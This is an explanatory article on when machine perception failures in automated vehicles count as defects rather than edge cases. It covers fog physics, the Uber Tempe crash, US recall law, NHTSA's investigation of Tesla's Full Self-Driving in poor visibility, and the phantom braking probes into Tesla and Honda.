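# When an AI perception failure counts as a defect and when it is an acceptable edge case

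## What perception failure, defect and edge case mean

Machine perception is the part of an automated system that turns raw sensor signals into a description of its surroundings, such as "a car, 50 metres ahead, not moving". Most current systems do this with learned models, which are programs trained on examples, whereas older software followed rules written by engineers. A perception failure is an error in that description. The system misses an object, reports one that is not there, mislabels one, or loses its view of the road without detecting the loss.

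All learned models make some of these errors, and nobody expects the number to reach zero, so someone has to decide which ones point to a defect, a fault in the design that the maker ought to fix or pay for. Others are tolerable because the task is hard, and engineers, spokespeople and journalists tend to call these "edge cases". Most disputes over the distinction have involved cars, since crashes leave victims and data logs, and much of the vocabulary comes from driving.

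### One stopped car, from sensor to brakes

Picture a car that has broken down in its lane on a foggy morning, with an automated car coming up behind it. The fog affects some sensors far more than others. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a dataset of simulated drives, modelled the light that reaches a camera pixel as

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

where $J$ is the light from the object, $A$ the grey light of the fog, $d$ the distance and $\beta$ the density of the fog. As $d$ grows, $t$ shrinks and the pixel fades to grey. Visibility, on their definition, is the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. Put the stopped car at exactly that distance, 50 metres in dense fog, and the camera keeps a twentieth of the contrast. Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, has to send its pulse through the fog twice, so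 a twentieth of a twentieth comes back, a quarter of one per cent of the normal return. Radar hardly suffers. Its waves are about 4 millimetres long, and the droplets measure a few hundredths of a millimetre at most.

A typical lidar unit reports only the two or three strongest echoes along each laser ray and discards the rest. In fog, the droplets send back echoes too. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) parked one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres from a lidar, blew machine-made fog in between, and recorded the full signal before any echoes were discarded. In their hardest condition, where fog cut the reflections to less than 40% of normal, the object's echo ranked among the three strongest on only 34.9% of the rays aimed at it. The exact figure may not carry over from patchy, machine-made fog to a foggy motorway, but the mechanism does. An object can be lost before the data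 reaches any learned model, and a miss of that kind comes from the choice of sensors and settings.

If enough signal survives, a detection model estimates whether anything is there. It can fail to detect the stopped car, which is a false negative, or miss, or it can detect something that does not exist, which is a false positive, or false alarm. Fog also causes false positives, because a lidar can register a dense patch of droplets as a surface nearer than the car.

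Classification labels a detected object as a car, truck, pedestrian or unknown. A system might detect an object at 80 metres but not label it a car until 40. In a 2026 letter to Tesla about crashes in poor visibility, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for separate figures for maximum detection distance and maximum classification distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

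A car should avoid unknown objects too, but a wrong label can still be dangerous because it can disrupt tracking. Tracking joins successive detections into one object with a speed and a likely path. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the software's record. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next four seconds, the label switched between vehicle, "other" and bicycle, and the software dropped her tracking history at every switch. Without a history, it predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted long enough to build one, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, but she was walking into the vehicle's path. The software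 kept detecting her and logged no sensor fault.

The next step is a decision threshold, the amount of evidence that the designers require before the car brakes. Lowering it makes the car brake for shadows, but raising it makes the car brake late or not at all. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had the software delay braking for one second after it detected an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. In Tempe, that second began 1.2 seconds before impact. Tesla used a different safeguard, which came to light after one of its cars hit a stationary fire truck in Culver City, California, in January 2018. According to NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, automatic emergency braking required radar and camera to agree. Under that rule, a car in the fog would not brake automatically if its camera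 had lost the stopped car, even if its radar still detected it.

Braking is not part of perception. By the last second before the crash in Tempe, the software had perceived the scene well enough to place a bicycle in the car's path. The one-second delay followed, and then the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because the designers had reserved emergency braking for collisions that it could still prevent. Those were the designers' choices about how the car should respond, and calling them perception failures would hide that.

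A perception system can also fail to recognize that fog has degraded its view, which is a separate failure from missing a particular object. The camera still delivers an image in thick fog, and the model may interpret it as an empty road, so catching this failure takes a separate check on the quality of the input. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which Tesla's camera-based driver assistance "lost track of or never detected" the vehicle ahead, and warned that its cameras had degraded only immediately before the crash or not at all. A system that misses a stopped car can still slow down or alert the driver, but only if it detects the fog.

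### The missing specification

When a bolt snaps below its rated load, an engineer can check it against the drawing and call it faulty, but a perception model has no equivalent of that drawing. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian is. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics and software, assumes that engineers can write down completely what a component must do and then check the component against it. This is hard to do for human categories, because rules capture them only in part and examples have to supply the rest. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) cites the dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", which excludes someone in a wheelchair. The woman in Tempe met that definition, but Uber's software never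 labelled her a pedestrian.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) points out that engineers turn to machine learning because they cannot state the requirement clearly enough to program it. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set does not count as a specification. A specification covers every possible input, whereas a training set covers only its own examples, may not represent the road, and often has the fewest examples of dangerous situations because those are rare. After weighting the checking methods in ISO 26262 by how strongly the standard recommends each, they found that about half become unusable without a specification, even if engineers can interpret the model's inner workings.

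Specifying performance can close part of the gap. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) separates concept specification (what a pedestrian is) from performance specification (how well the system must detect one), and the second is easier to write down. A manufacturer could commit to detecting 99 of every 100 stopped cars at 50 metres in fog of a stated density. But only a pattern of misses could breach that commitment, because it allows for some misses, so a single miss would not be a breach here either.

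Actual practice looks looser. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports that the practitioners interviewed had difficulty specifying requirements in advance and often relied on scenarios and lists of operating conditions. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026), based on interviews with 13 practitioners and three researchers, describes a "semantic drift" in which the model's behaviour changes as engineers update it, and the written requirements no longer match what the system does. These problems don't make a wrong output acceptable, but they mean that a critic who calls one a defect usually has to use a standard from outside the design documents, such as a failure rate or the conduct of a careful driver.

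### What "edge case" runs together

The British standards body BSI first defined an edge case, in January 2020, as a scenario in which extreme or rare conditions challenge a system's capabilities. It narrowed the term within months. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) defines it as a "rare but plausible" value of a single parameter, such as an unusually low sun, and calls a combination of such values a "corner case". Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, prefers a definition that doesn't depend on rarity. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines an edge case as anything that the training data lack or under-represent, however common it is on the road. High-visibility vests, for example, are an edge case if the training drives avoided construction zones.

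This comes close to what machine-learning researchers call an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the model's training data. Koopman imagines a model trained on dry roads and wet roads. A frozen road lies far outside both categories, while a damp road lies between them and the model may treat it arbitrarily as either. Familiar things can also combine in unfamiliar ways. A passer-by resting a hand on a stop sign and a construction worker holding one both involve a person and a stop sign, but they call for different driving. Some unaltered photographs of everyday subjects also reliably fool classifiers, and researchers call these natural adversarial examples. Koopman also says that, equipment faults aside, every mistake by an automated vehicle is by definition an edge case. That seems too strong as a description, since models also err on inputs well covered in training, but under his definition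 nobody could excuse a mistake by calling it an edge case, which is useful.

An operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the makers designed a driving system. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) includes limits on geography and time of day. In Tempe, Uber confined its vehicle to mapped routes at up to 45 mph, ruled out heavy rain and snow, and set no limit on lighting. A dark road was therefore inside the domain, but the NTSB found that the design did not consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. That mismatch is hard to defend because the makers had declared the road fit for the system by including it in the domain.

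When a company calls a failure an edge case, listeners may take this to mean that the situation was rare, that nobody could have foreseen it, and that the failure is excusable. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations where drivers must yield to crossing jet fighters. Few drivers will ever encounter one, but anyone mapping the road would find it, and people would not accept a car failing to stop there.

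A failure that is unforeseeable but neither rare nor excusable is harder to find, because people can foresee most common situations. But they may not foresee how the model will react to them. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or construction zones. Yellow raincoats are common, and failing to detect road workers is inexcusable. It is debatable whether the weakness was unforeseeable or just unforeseen, since testing exposed it.

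The fog example shows an excusable failure. When visibility is 50 metres, a camera-based system does not detect a stopped car 150 metres away. Fog is common and anyone could predict the miss, but it does no harm as long as the vehicle using the system is travelling slowly enough to stop within the distance its cameras cover.

People use "edge case" loosely, even for sun glare, which is neither rare nor unforeseeable. NHTSA's 2026 letter listed glare, with fog and airborne dust, among conditions "relatively common during vehicle operation", and any driver heading west at sunset can expect it. Yet InsideEVs' *'All This Just For a Waymo To Drive Better'*, an article about low sun and Tesla's cameras, describes lidar and radar as backup "for resilience in edge cases". Calling glare an edge case can then only mean that a failure in glare is excusable, which needs a separate argument.

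### Who else is watching the road

That argument depends partly on whether a human was supervising. A human must supervise a driver assistance system and remains responsible for driving, while driverless operation has no human supervisor. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the numbered levels of automation, describes levels 3 to 5 as performing the complete driving task, including crash avoidance. Level 3 doesn't fit neatly into either category because a human must still take over on request.

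In the Culver City crash, a Tesla using driver assistance hit a fire truck. The vehicle ahead changed lanes three to four seconds before impact, revealing the truck. The Tesla accelerated towards its preset speed, and its system detected the truck only 0.49 seconds before impact. Tesla's manual had warned that the car might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially at higher speeds and when the vehicle in front moves out of the way. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, to use contrary to the manufacturer's guidance, and to a design that let the driver disengage from driving. In a driverless car, there would be no driver to heed the manual's warning or share responsibility for the same miss.

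Driverless services employ remote assistants, who advise the car when it requests help. Koopman observes that this works only if the car detects that it is having difficulty, and that machine learning tends to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. The safeguard also fails if the car doesn't detect a loss of vision.

### Three legal questions

A single crash can raise three separate questions in US law.

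NHTSA can order a recall for a safety-related defect, which is a fault in design, construction or performance that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The agency considers the future harm that a class of vehicles may cause and, according to NHTSA (2016), need not wait for an injury before acting.

Another question is whether the product has a design defect, a flaw in its plan that every unit shares and that makes it unreasonably dangerous. In many states, the injured person has to show that there was a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible one that would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost.

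Negligence depends on whether a driver, an operator or a company failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure caused the harm. A jury can find both that an inattentive driver was negligent and that the car had a design defect, and then divide the responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer.

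## Tesla's driver assistance in glare and fog, and the US recall test

Tesla sells a driver assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary roads using only cameras, and the driver has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether FSD has a safety-related defect, because cars using it have crashed in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. There is no engineering drawing to check FSD's perception against, so the agency has to argue from the general law of recalls, which judges developed decades ago in cases about wheels, steering parts and carburetors.

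### How the recall test works

NHTSA explained how it interprets the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in a 2016 enforcement bulletin. The bulletin is nonbinding guidance, but it is based on the Act and on court decisions under it. The agency considers software to be vehicle equipment, including updates that a maker sends out after the sale. It can order a recall even if no technical standard exists for the equipment, but it has to establish the defect and the unreasonable risk separately.

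The main decisions come from suits between the US government and General Motors, each known by the part or car in dispute. In *Wheels* (1975), a federal appeals court held that a vehicle or part is defective when it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". The court defined "significant" as more than trivial and did not require a substantial percentage of the total. Whether a number is significant depends on how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, how much safe operation depends on the part, and how severe the harm is. A few failures could be enough to make steering defective but would not be enough for a car radio.

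"Normal operation" includes misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. The court wrote that the Act protects even an owner "who is lackadaisical, who neglects regular maintenance". It also allowed the agency to prove a defect from the performance record alone, without explaining why the part fails.

*X-Cars* (1988) added a comparison of the suspect vehicles' failure rate with that of their peers. This comparison matters a great deal for perception, because a raw count of misses cannot distinguish a bad system from an ordinary one.

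Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on the harm likely to follow. In *Carburetors* (1977), the court looked for a likelihood that the defect would lead to a "non-negligible" number of crashes, injuries or deaths. Because the hazard was a sudden engine fire, it considered even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries too many. NHTSA therefore need not wait for an injury, and in its reading a defect stays safety-related even if the expected number of failures is falling. *Pitman Arms* (1977) concerned a steering part whose failure makes the driver lose control of the car. The court held that a systematic defect prevalent in a class of vehicles is an unreasonable risk on its face. NHTSA also lists failures that it may treat as safety-related in themselves, however few accidents they are likely to cause. The list includes fire, loss of control and, from a 1978 case about Ford's windscreen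 wipers, loss of visibility.

The agency claims that it can find a defect without a performance record when engineers know the root cause of a hazard, and that software can be defective even if it has never failed on the road. This rule is harder to apply to a learned model than to a carburetor.

Two other passages in the bulletin closely fit FSD. NHTSA accepts that manufacturers need not build vehicles that "never fail", but it wants them to consider designs that limit the danger when something does. It also warns that a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers give up control but doesn't adequately account for a distracted driver having to take it back suddenly.

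This test has no separate exception for edge cases. A situation's rarity matters only because it lowers the failure rate, and a severe enough hazard can outweigh a low rate.

### What the agency alleges

The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) on 17 October 2024. NHTSA had received four crash reports under its Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. In one of the crashes, a Tesla had struck and killed a pedestrian. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars, and the agency described the problem as a failure "to react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions". NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), sent to Tesla less than three weeks later, alleged that FSD failed "to fully detect or respond appropriately" to such conditions.

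Those descriptions were broad enough to cover a car that detected the fog but did not slow down, and arguably a car whose cameras could not detect the vehicle ahead.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which could give it grounds to seek a recall, as Transport Topics reported. The case now covers 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The agency has also narrowed the alleged defect to a failure of FSD's "degradation detection system" to "detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". This part of the software checks whether the cameras' view is still good enough to drive by. Tesla built it in 2021, when the company began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone.

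The agency alleges that the car kept driving as if its cameras could see clearly, and that the driver, who was there to step in, did not find out in time that they couldn't. It does not allege that blinded cameras are a defect in themselves. A low enough sun blinds any camera, and it dazzles people too.

This makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that the task was too hard. Picking out a grey car in grey fog may be at the limit of what cameras can do, but detecting the fog itself ought to be easier. The agency's definition of reduced visibility also generally excludes conditions that a car can overcome itself, such as rain that the wipers clear or darkness that the headlights light up. In the conditions that remain, the car should at least warn the driver.

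The narrower wording also helps Tesla, because if the defect is only the failure to warn, Tesla could fix it with earlier detection and a better alert, without putting radar back into three million cars.

Detecting degradation is still a perception task, however, and can fail in the same ways. Fog can be harder to notice than glare that washes out half the picture. By the formula that Panwar and colleagues used for fog, when visibility is 200 metres, the road surface 10 metres ahead keeps about 86% of its contrast, while a car 100 metres ahead keeps about 22%. Much of the image still looks fine, so a detector that judges the picture as a whole could easily miss that the distant part, which matters most at speed, has faded.

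The warning must also come early enough for the driver to act on it. Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 70 mph, about 31 metres a second, towards a stopped car. A driver who takes a second and a half to react covers 47 metres before touching the brake. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 70 metres. The alert therefore has to sound at least 117 metres from the stopped car, nearly four seconds before the Tesla would hit it at that speed, and earlier still if the driver first has to look up and work out what is wrong. In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, when it alerts the driver, and how long after that FSD hands over control. The agency has not said publicly how many seconds would satisfy it.

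### What the investigation has found

Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of the same kind, in which the alert came late or not at all and FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The two failures tend to occur together because conditions that obscure the cameras' view of the road also obscure the traffic on it.

According to NHTSA's timeline, the fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to its degradation detection system the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update but doesn't prove it.

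Tesla then reviewed the nine crashes and told the agency that the update might have affected three of them, had the cars been running it. This could mean that an earlier warning would have prevented a crash or only that the alert would have come somewhat sooner, and Tesla's method is not public. Still, Tesla has come close to conceding that it could have built a better detector for those three crashes. Its analysis gives no reason to think the revised detector would have helped in the other six, which may be why the agency's concern extends to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

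When the agency upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Under the reasoning in *Carburetors*, a defective product remains defective even if the number of expected failures is falling, so a fix that has reached only part of the fleet would not settle the matter for the rest. In its July letter, the agency asked Tesla whether it intends to file a recall for each relevant change and, if not, to give its technical or legal reasons.

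On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also described "direct photon-counting", a way of using the camera's signal that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If it works, it could remove the need for a warning in glare, rather than just making the warning earlier. The agency has asked for the test results and a list of the hardware versions that can use it. Tesla's public claim did not cover fog or dust, the other two conditions in the case.

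In 2024, however, Tesla made the "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore alarms that sound too often, but a silent alert is little help to a driver who isn't looking at the screen. The agency has asked for any studies behind the decision.

Much of the dispute is about how far Tesla may rely on drivers to watch the road. Tesla states in its manuals that the driver must supervise at all times. Its public messages have been looser, and the July letter lists fifteen of them for Tesla to defend or correct. Tesla posted that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video describing how FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. When a user asked whether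 it was now possible to text while FSD drove, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, had already written to Tesla about a statement that a coming update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

These statements matter under *Wheels* because the court's rule covers foreseeable misuse, and a maker can hardly call inattention unforeseeable after encouraging it. An opposing argument is that a driver with a clear windscreen can see fog as well as any sensor can and needs no alert. This has some force for fog, but less when the driver has been told that the car copes in all conditions, because seeing the fog does not show the driver that the cameras no longer detect the car ahead.

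### What a root cause would be

NHTSA could make its case by counting failures or by showing a root cause. Showing a root cause is attractive when there are only nine crashes to count, but it is unclear what a root cause is in a learned model.

In ordinary software, the root cause of a failure is an instruction that an engineer can find and rewrite. A learned detector has no line of code that deals with glare. Training adjusted its many numerical settings together, and an engineer who traced a missed warning through them would find only arithmetic, with no step that was a mistake.

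The agency can't have meant the rule's "known root cause" to include the general reason learned models err, which is well understood: they extend a finite set of examples to situations that differ from those examples. If that reason counted, every learned model would be defective on the day of its release, before a single failure, and the agency does not demand vehicles that never fail.

A narrower version seems workable. Investigators would identify a kind of scene where the system reliably fails and a design decision that causes the failure, then show that a different decision changes the result. They would not need to understand the model's inner workings. Several requests in the July letter seem aimed at finding this kind of decision, though the agency does not describe them that way.

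Training data is an obvious possible cause. The agency asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test two versions of the detector, called the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. If the Legacy version was trained on hardly any images of a low sun, and adding them fixed the failure, most engineers would accept the shortage as the cause.

Another candidate is the threshold at which the detector declares the view degraded. NHTSA asked Tesla for every change it had made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless slowing in poor visibility, and for any effect on misses. (NHTSA separately investigated complaints of Teslas braking for no reason, and has closed that case.) If Tesla raised a threshold to reduce false alarms and missed warnings then increased, that decision would be about as close to a root cause as a learned system allows,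 because somebody made it on a known date and could reverse it. It would not necessarily be a bad decision, since reducing false alarms also has value.

Tesla's finding about the three crashes is also relevant because it comes from comparing the old detector with the new one on the same events, which is the right kind of experiment. If the full analysis shows that the new version warns several seconds earlier, it will identify what the old one lacked. If the difference is marginal, the agency will again have to rely on counting incidents.

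### Radar and the document called "Radar Saves Us"

The choice of sensors could also be a root cause, and it has attracted most of the publicity. The papers Tesla gave NHTSA included an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In July, the agency asked for all related material because the document seemed relevant to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

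The text of Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that the document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own analysis of crashes that radar would catch and cameras miss. A three-word title is too little evidence for that inference, since the document could also be a proposal that Tesla's engineers tested and rejected, or a study of a single function.

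The same article gives the fullest account of Musk's case, based on private messages he sent to its author. Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed when Tesla chose to rely on cameras alone. He argued that ordinary radar added more noise than information, so a car with both sensors would be less safe than one with only cameras. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available, and reports that some of Tesla's engineers had warned Musk against the decision.

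Musk's argument has some merit. Radar works very well in fog, but designers have to decide what the car does when radar detects an obstacle and the cameras don't. Requiring both to detect it before the car brakes, as the Culver City Tesla did, wastes radar's advantage. Letting the car brake on radar alone would cause more false alarms. Radar could also help detect when the cameras have lost their view, which bears more directly on the alleged defect. If radar keeps detecting a vehicle that the cameras don't, the mismatch is evidence that the cameras can't see properly, and the system could use it to warn the driver. The document might reveal whether Tesla's engineers considered this.

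A vehicle can be defective even if its maker didn't know about the problem, and *Wheels* allows NHTSA to rely on the performance record alone. The agency's bulletin doesn't support Electrek's further argument that proof of Tesla's knowledge would turn a design choice into a defect. Tesla's knowledge still matters because an internal analysis could supply the root cause that NHTSA would otherwise have to find for itself, and because manufacturers must promptly report the safety defects they discover. NHTSA also doesn't have to show that cameras with radar were a reasonable alternative design. That question belongs to product liability, the field in which a Florida jury found against Tesla in 2025 over a crash involving Autopilot, its older driver assistance system.

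### Nine crashes out of how many

Nine crashes among 3,203,754 cars is about 2.8 per million, but that small figure isn't a useful failure rate.

The count of cars includes every Tesla in the United States on which FSD has ever been active, so an owner who tried it for a weekend counts as much as one who commutes with it daily. The figure also isn't adjusted for time. In October 2024, the agency had counted four crashes among 2.4 million cars, or 1.7 per million. The rise to 2.8 doesn't necessarily mean that FSD got worse, because seventeen more months had passed and investigators had been looking for more cases.

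Miles driven would be better, provided that they are the right miles:

$$\text{crash rate in poor visibility} = \frac{N}{M \times p}$$

Here $N$ is the number of crashes in glare, fog or dust with FSD engaged, $M$ is the number of miles driven with FSD engaged, and $p$ is the share of those miles driven in such conditions. The agency has asked Tesla for $M$, broken down by month and driving mode. It did not ask Tesla to split those miles by visibility, so $p$ will remain unknown unless Tesla volunteers it.

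The gap matters because $p$ could be almost anything. If FSD had driven five billion miles in total (an invented figure) and 1% of them were in poor visibility, nine crashes would mean one for every 5.6 million such miles. If only 0.1% were, perhaps because drivers tend to switch FSD off when the view gets bad, the same nine crashes would mean one for every 560,000 miles, a rate ten times as high. Judging either rate would require comparing it with the rate for human drivers, or for other companies' systems, in similar fog and glare.

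Broad mileage figures don't show how FSD performs in conditions such as fog. In one of the posts that NHTSA has questioned, Tesla said its global fleet covers half a million miles every three and a half minutes, and concluded that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". That is about 200 million miles a day for the whole fleet, but Tesla did not indicate how many of those miles involved FSD, let alone FSD in fog. Office of Senator Markey (2026), in a letter to NHTSA that relied on a Reuters investigation, said that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics, and that the agency's own data collection had dangerous gaps.

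The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which opened a separate audit, NHTSA told Tesla that many of the company's crash reports had arrived several months or more after the crash. Six more incidents are under review. Including all six would bring the total to fifteen, or 4.7 per million cars, but the number of additional crashes that went unlabelled is unknown.

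There is a deeper trouble with counting crashes, which better mileage figures would not cure. The alleged defect is a missing warning, and most missing warnings do no harm, because the road happens to be empty or the driver brakes anyway. Crashes therefore measure the software, the driver and luck together. An attentive set of drivers could make a poor detector look good. The failure rate of the component, which is what *Wheels* points to, would be

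$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{degraded views without a warning}}{\text{all degraded views}}$$

A detector that fails to detect glare in 100 out of every 1,000 episodes has a miss rate of 10%, regardless of how many crashes result. The agency has asked for the detector's true and false positives and negatives, which would allow it to calculate this rate. These counts may be more useful than mileage figures, however large. However, they will come from Tesla's own datasets and depend on the accuracy of Tesla's labels. If the detector missed fog in a scene that nobody had labelled as foggy, the counts would not include that miss.

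The missing denominator weakens the agency's legal argument less than one might expect. *Wheels* requires only a more than trivial number of failures, and a small number can be enough when the hazard is a collision at speed. Fog and low sun will also keep recurring, which is most of what the agency needs to show future risk. But nine cases are few by the agency's own standards. In its earlier engineering analysis of Autopilot, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and found 211 in which the front of a Tesla had struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. Because the agency has so few cases and no peer comparison like the one in *X-Cars*, Tesla can reply that any driver assistance system would have had some crashes in the same weather.

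Tesla may supply the comparison itself. The July letter requests the company's tests in reduced visibility from before and after the move to cameras alone, and any comparisons between versions of the system. Older Teslas with radar are the closest peers to the newer ones. A clear drop in performance after 2021 would count heavily against Tesla, while steady or improving performance would support Musk's side of the radar argument.

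### Tesla's answers and the state of the case

The investigation appears to be still open as of December 2026. No recall or closing notice has been found, although a very recent one can't be ruled out. Tesla originally had until 12 August to answer the 24 requests in the July letter. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon-counting, the details of each crash and the changes that reduced false alarms. The mileage figures and the detector's error counts were still due on 12 August.

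Most of what Tesla has said in its defence is secret. Tesla sent its first answers with a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), which asks NHTSA to withhold the marked material "in perpetuity". The company argued that competitors could use the material to improve their own vehicles and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. Tesla answered follow-up questions in 2025, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that the company requested confidentiality for the whole response, so no public version exists. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) seeks the same protection for marked data on eight reported incidents.

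Some of this is ordinary commercial caution, and the agency often allows it. But outsiders know Tesla's account of the nine crashes only from a few sentences in NHTSA's summaries. If the 2026 answers are also kept confidential, the agency will have the mileage and the miss counts, but nobody else will be able to check the conclusions it draws from them.

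## Tesla's unexpected braking, and the trade between false alarms and misses

In the glare and fog case, NHTSA alleges that Teslas failed to detect that they had lost visibility. Tesla's driver assistance has also made the opposite error, slowing sharply for obstacles that did not exist. NHTSA investigated the unexpected braking for more than four years and closed the case without a recall, although it had thousands of reports, compared with nine crashes in the fog case.

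### A case with 25,900 reports and no crashes

NHTSA opened investigation PE22002 on 16 February 2022 (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022), after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Owners called the problem "phantom braking". With cruise control on at highway speed, the car would brake for no visible reason, often several times in one drive. By 4 May, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla requesting data, the agency had 758 complaints.

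NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 and gave its reasoning in a two-page document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Reuters reported the decision three days later in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had 25,731 reports, for a total of about 25,900 without duplicates. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. Many drivers described sunny days with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not leave their lane or come to a stop, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

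It is unclear how many of the 695,000 cars braked unexpectedly. If every report came from a different car, about one in 27 was affected. But NHTSA also lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers. If all the reports came from those cars, one in 196 was affected, with about seven reports per car.

The main danger of needless braking is a collision from behind. If a car loses 20 mph evenly over three seconds, a vehicle behind it that hasn't slowed gets about 13 metres closer. At 70 mph, a driver following two seconds behind starts with a gap of 63 metres and has plenty left. A tailgater half a second behind starts with 16 metres and ends up almost touching. The braking could therefore have caused crashes, but the record is reassuring. If one false braking in 5,000 had led to a reported crash, there would probably have been about five crashes among the 25,900 reports.

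Thousands of failures surely count as more than a trivial number under the recall test. The case for a recall was weak on the test's other element, unreasonable risk, and NHTSA cited "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the investigation did not rule out a safety-related defect. The investigation never went beyond a preliminary evaluation, and the agency must complete an engineering analysis before it can demand a recall, as Carrier Management (2024) reported in an article about Honda.

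NHTSA also relied on a fall in reports, to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates targeting the problem in February and March 2022, but complaints to the agency more than doubled between mid-February and early May, while Tesla was sending out the updates. NHTSA says complaints rose and fell with publicity, including news of the investigation itself. That makes them a poor measure of how often the cars braked. Some owners may also have got used to the problem and stopped reporting it, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the fall to three.

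The closing document does not address whether the cars now miss more real obstacles. A manufacturer can reduce false braking, and complaints about it, by improving the perception model or just by requiring more evidence before the car brakes.

### Honda's false braking

Five days after it opened the Tesla case, NHTSA opened another about Honda's Accord and CR-V. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (NHTSA, 2022) listed 278 complaints about an estimated 1.7 million vehicles. The Honda case had fewer complaints than the Tesla case and covered far more vehicles, but the agency already had six reports of crashes.

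NHTSA upgraded its Honda investigation to an engineering analysis, EA24002, in April 2024 and widened it to about three million vehicles. By then, the agency had received 1,294 complaints and knew of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. Relative to the number of cars, Tesla owners eventually complained to the agency about four times as often as Honda owners had by that date. Carrier Management reported 2,876 Honda complaints, apparently including those made to Honda, and by that count about one in 60 involved a crash. The share of all false braking incidents that end in a crash is probably lower, because people are more likely to report those that do. The same bias applies to the Tesla complaints, but none of them involved a crash.

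The difference probably comes from the kind of braking. Honda's Collision Mitigation Braking System is an emergency system, meant to brake hard just before a collision. The Tesla complaints concerned slowing by cruise control and the features built on it, and NHTSA explicitly distinguished this slowing from automatic emergency braking. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes a second Honda analysis, which covers 295,125 Insights and Passports and 475 reports, three of which allege a crash.

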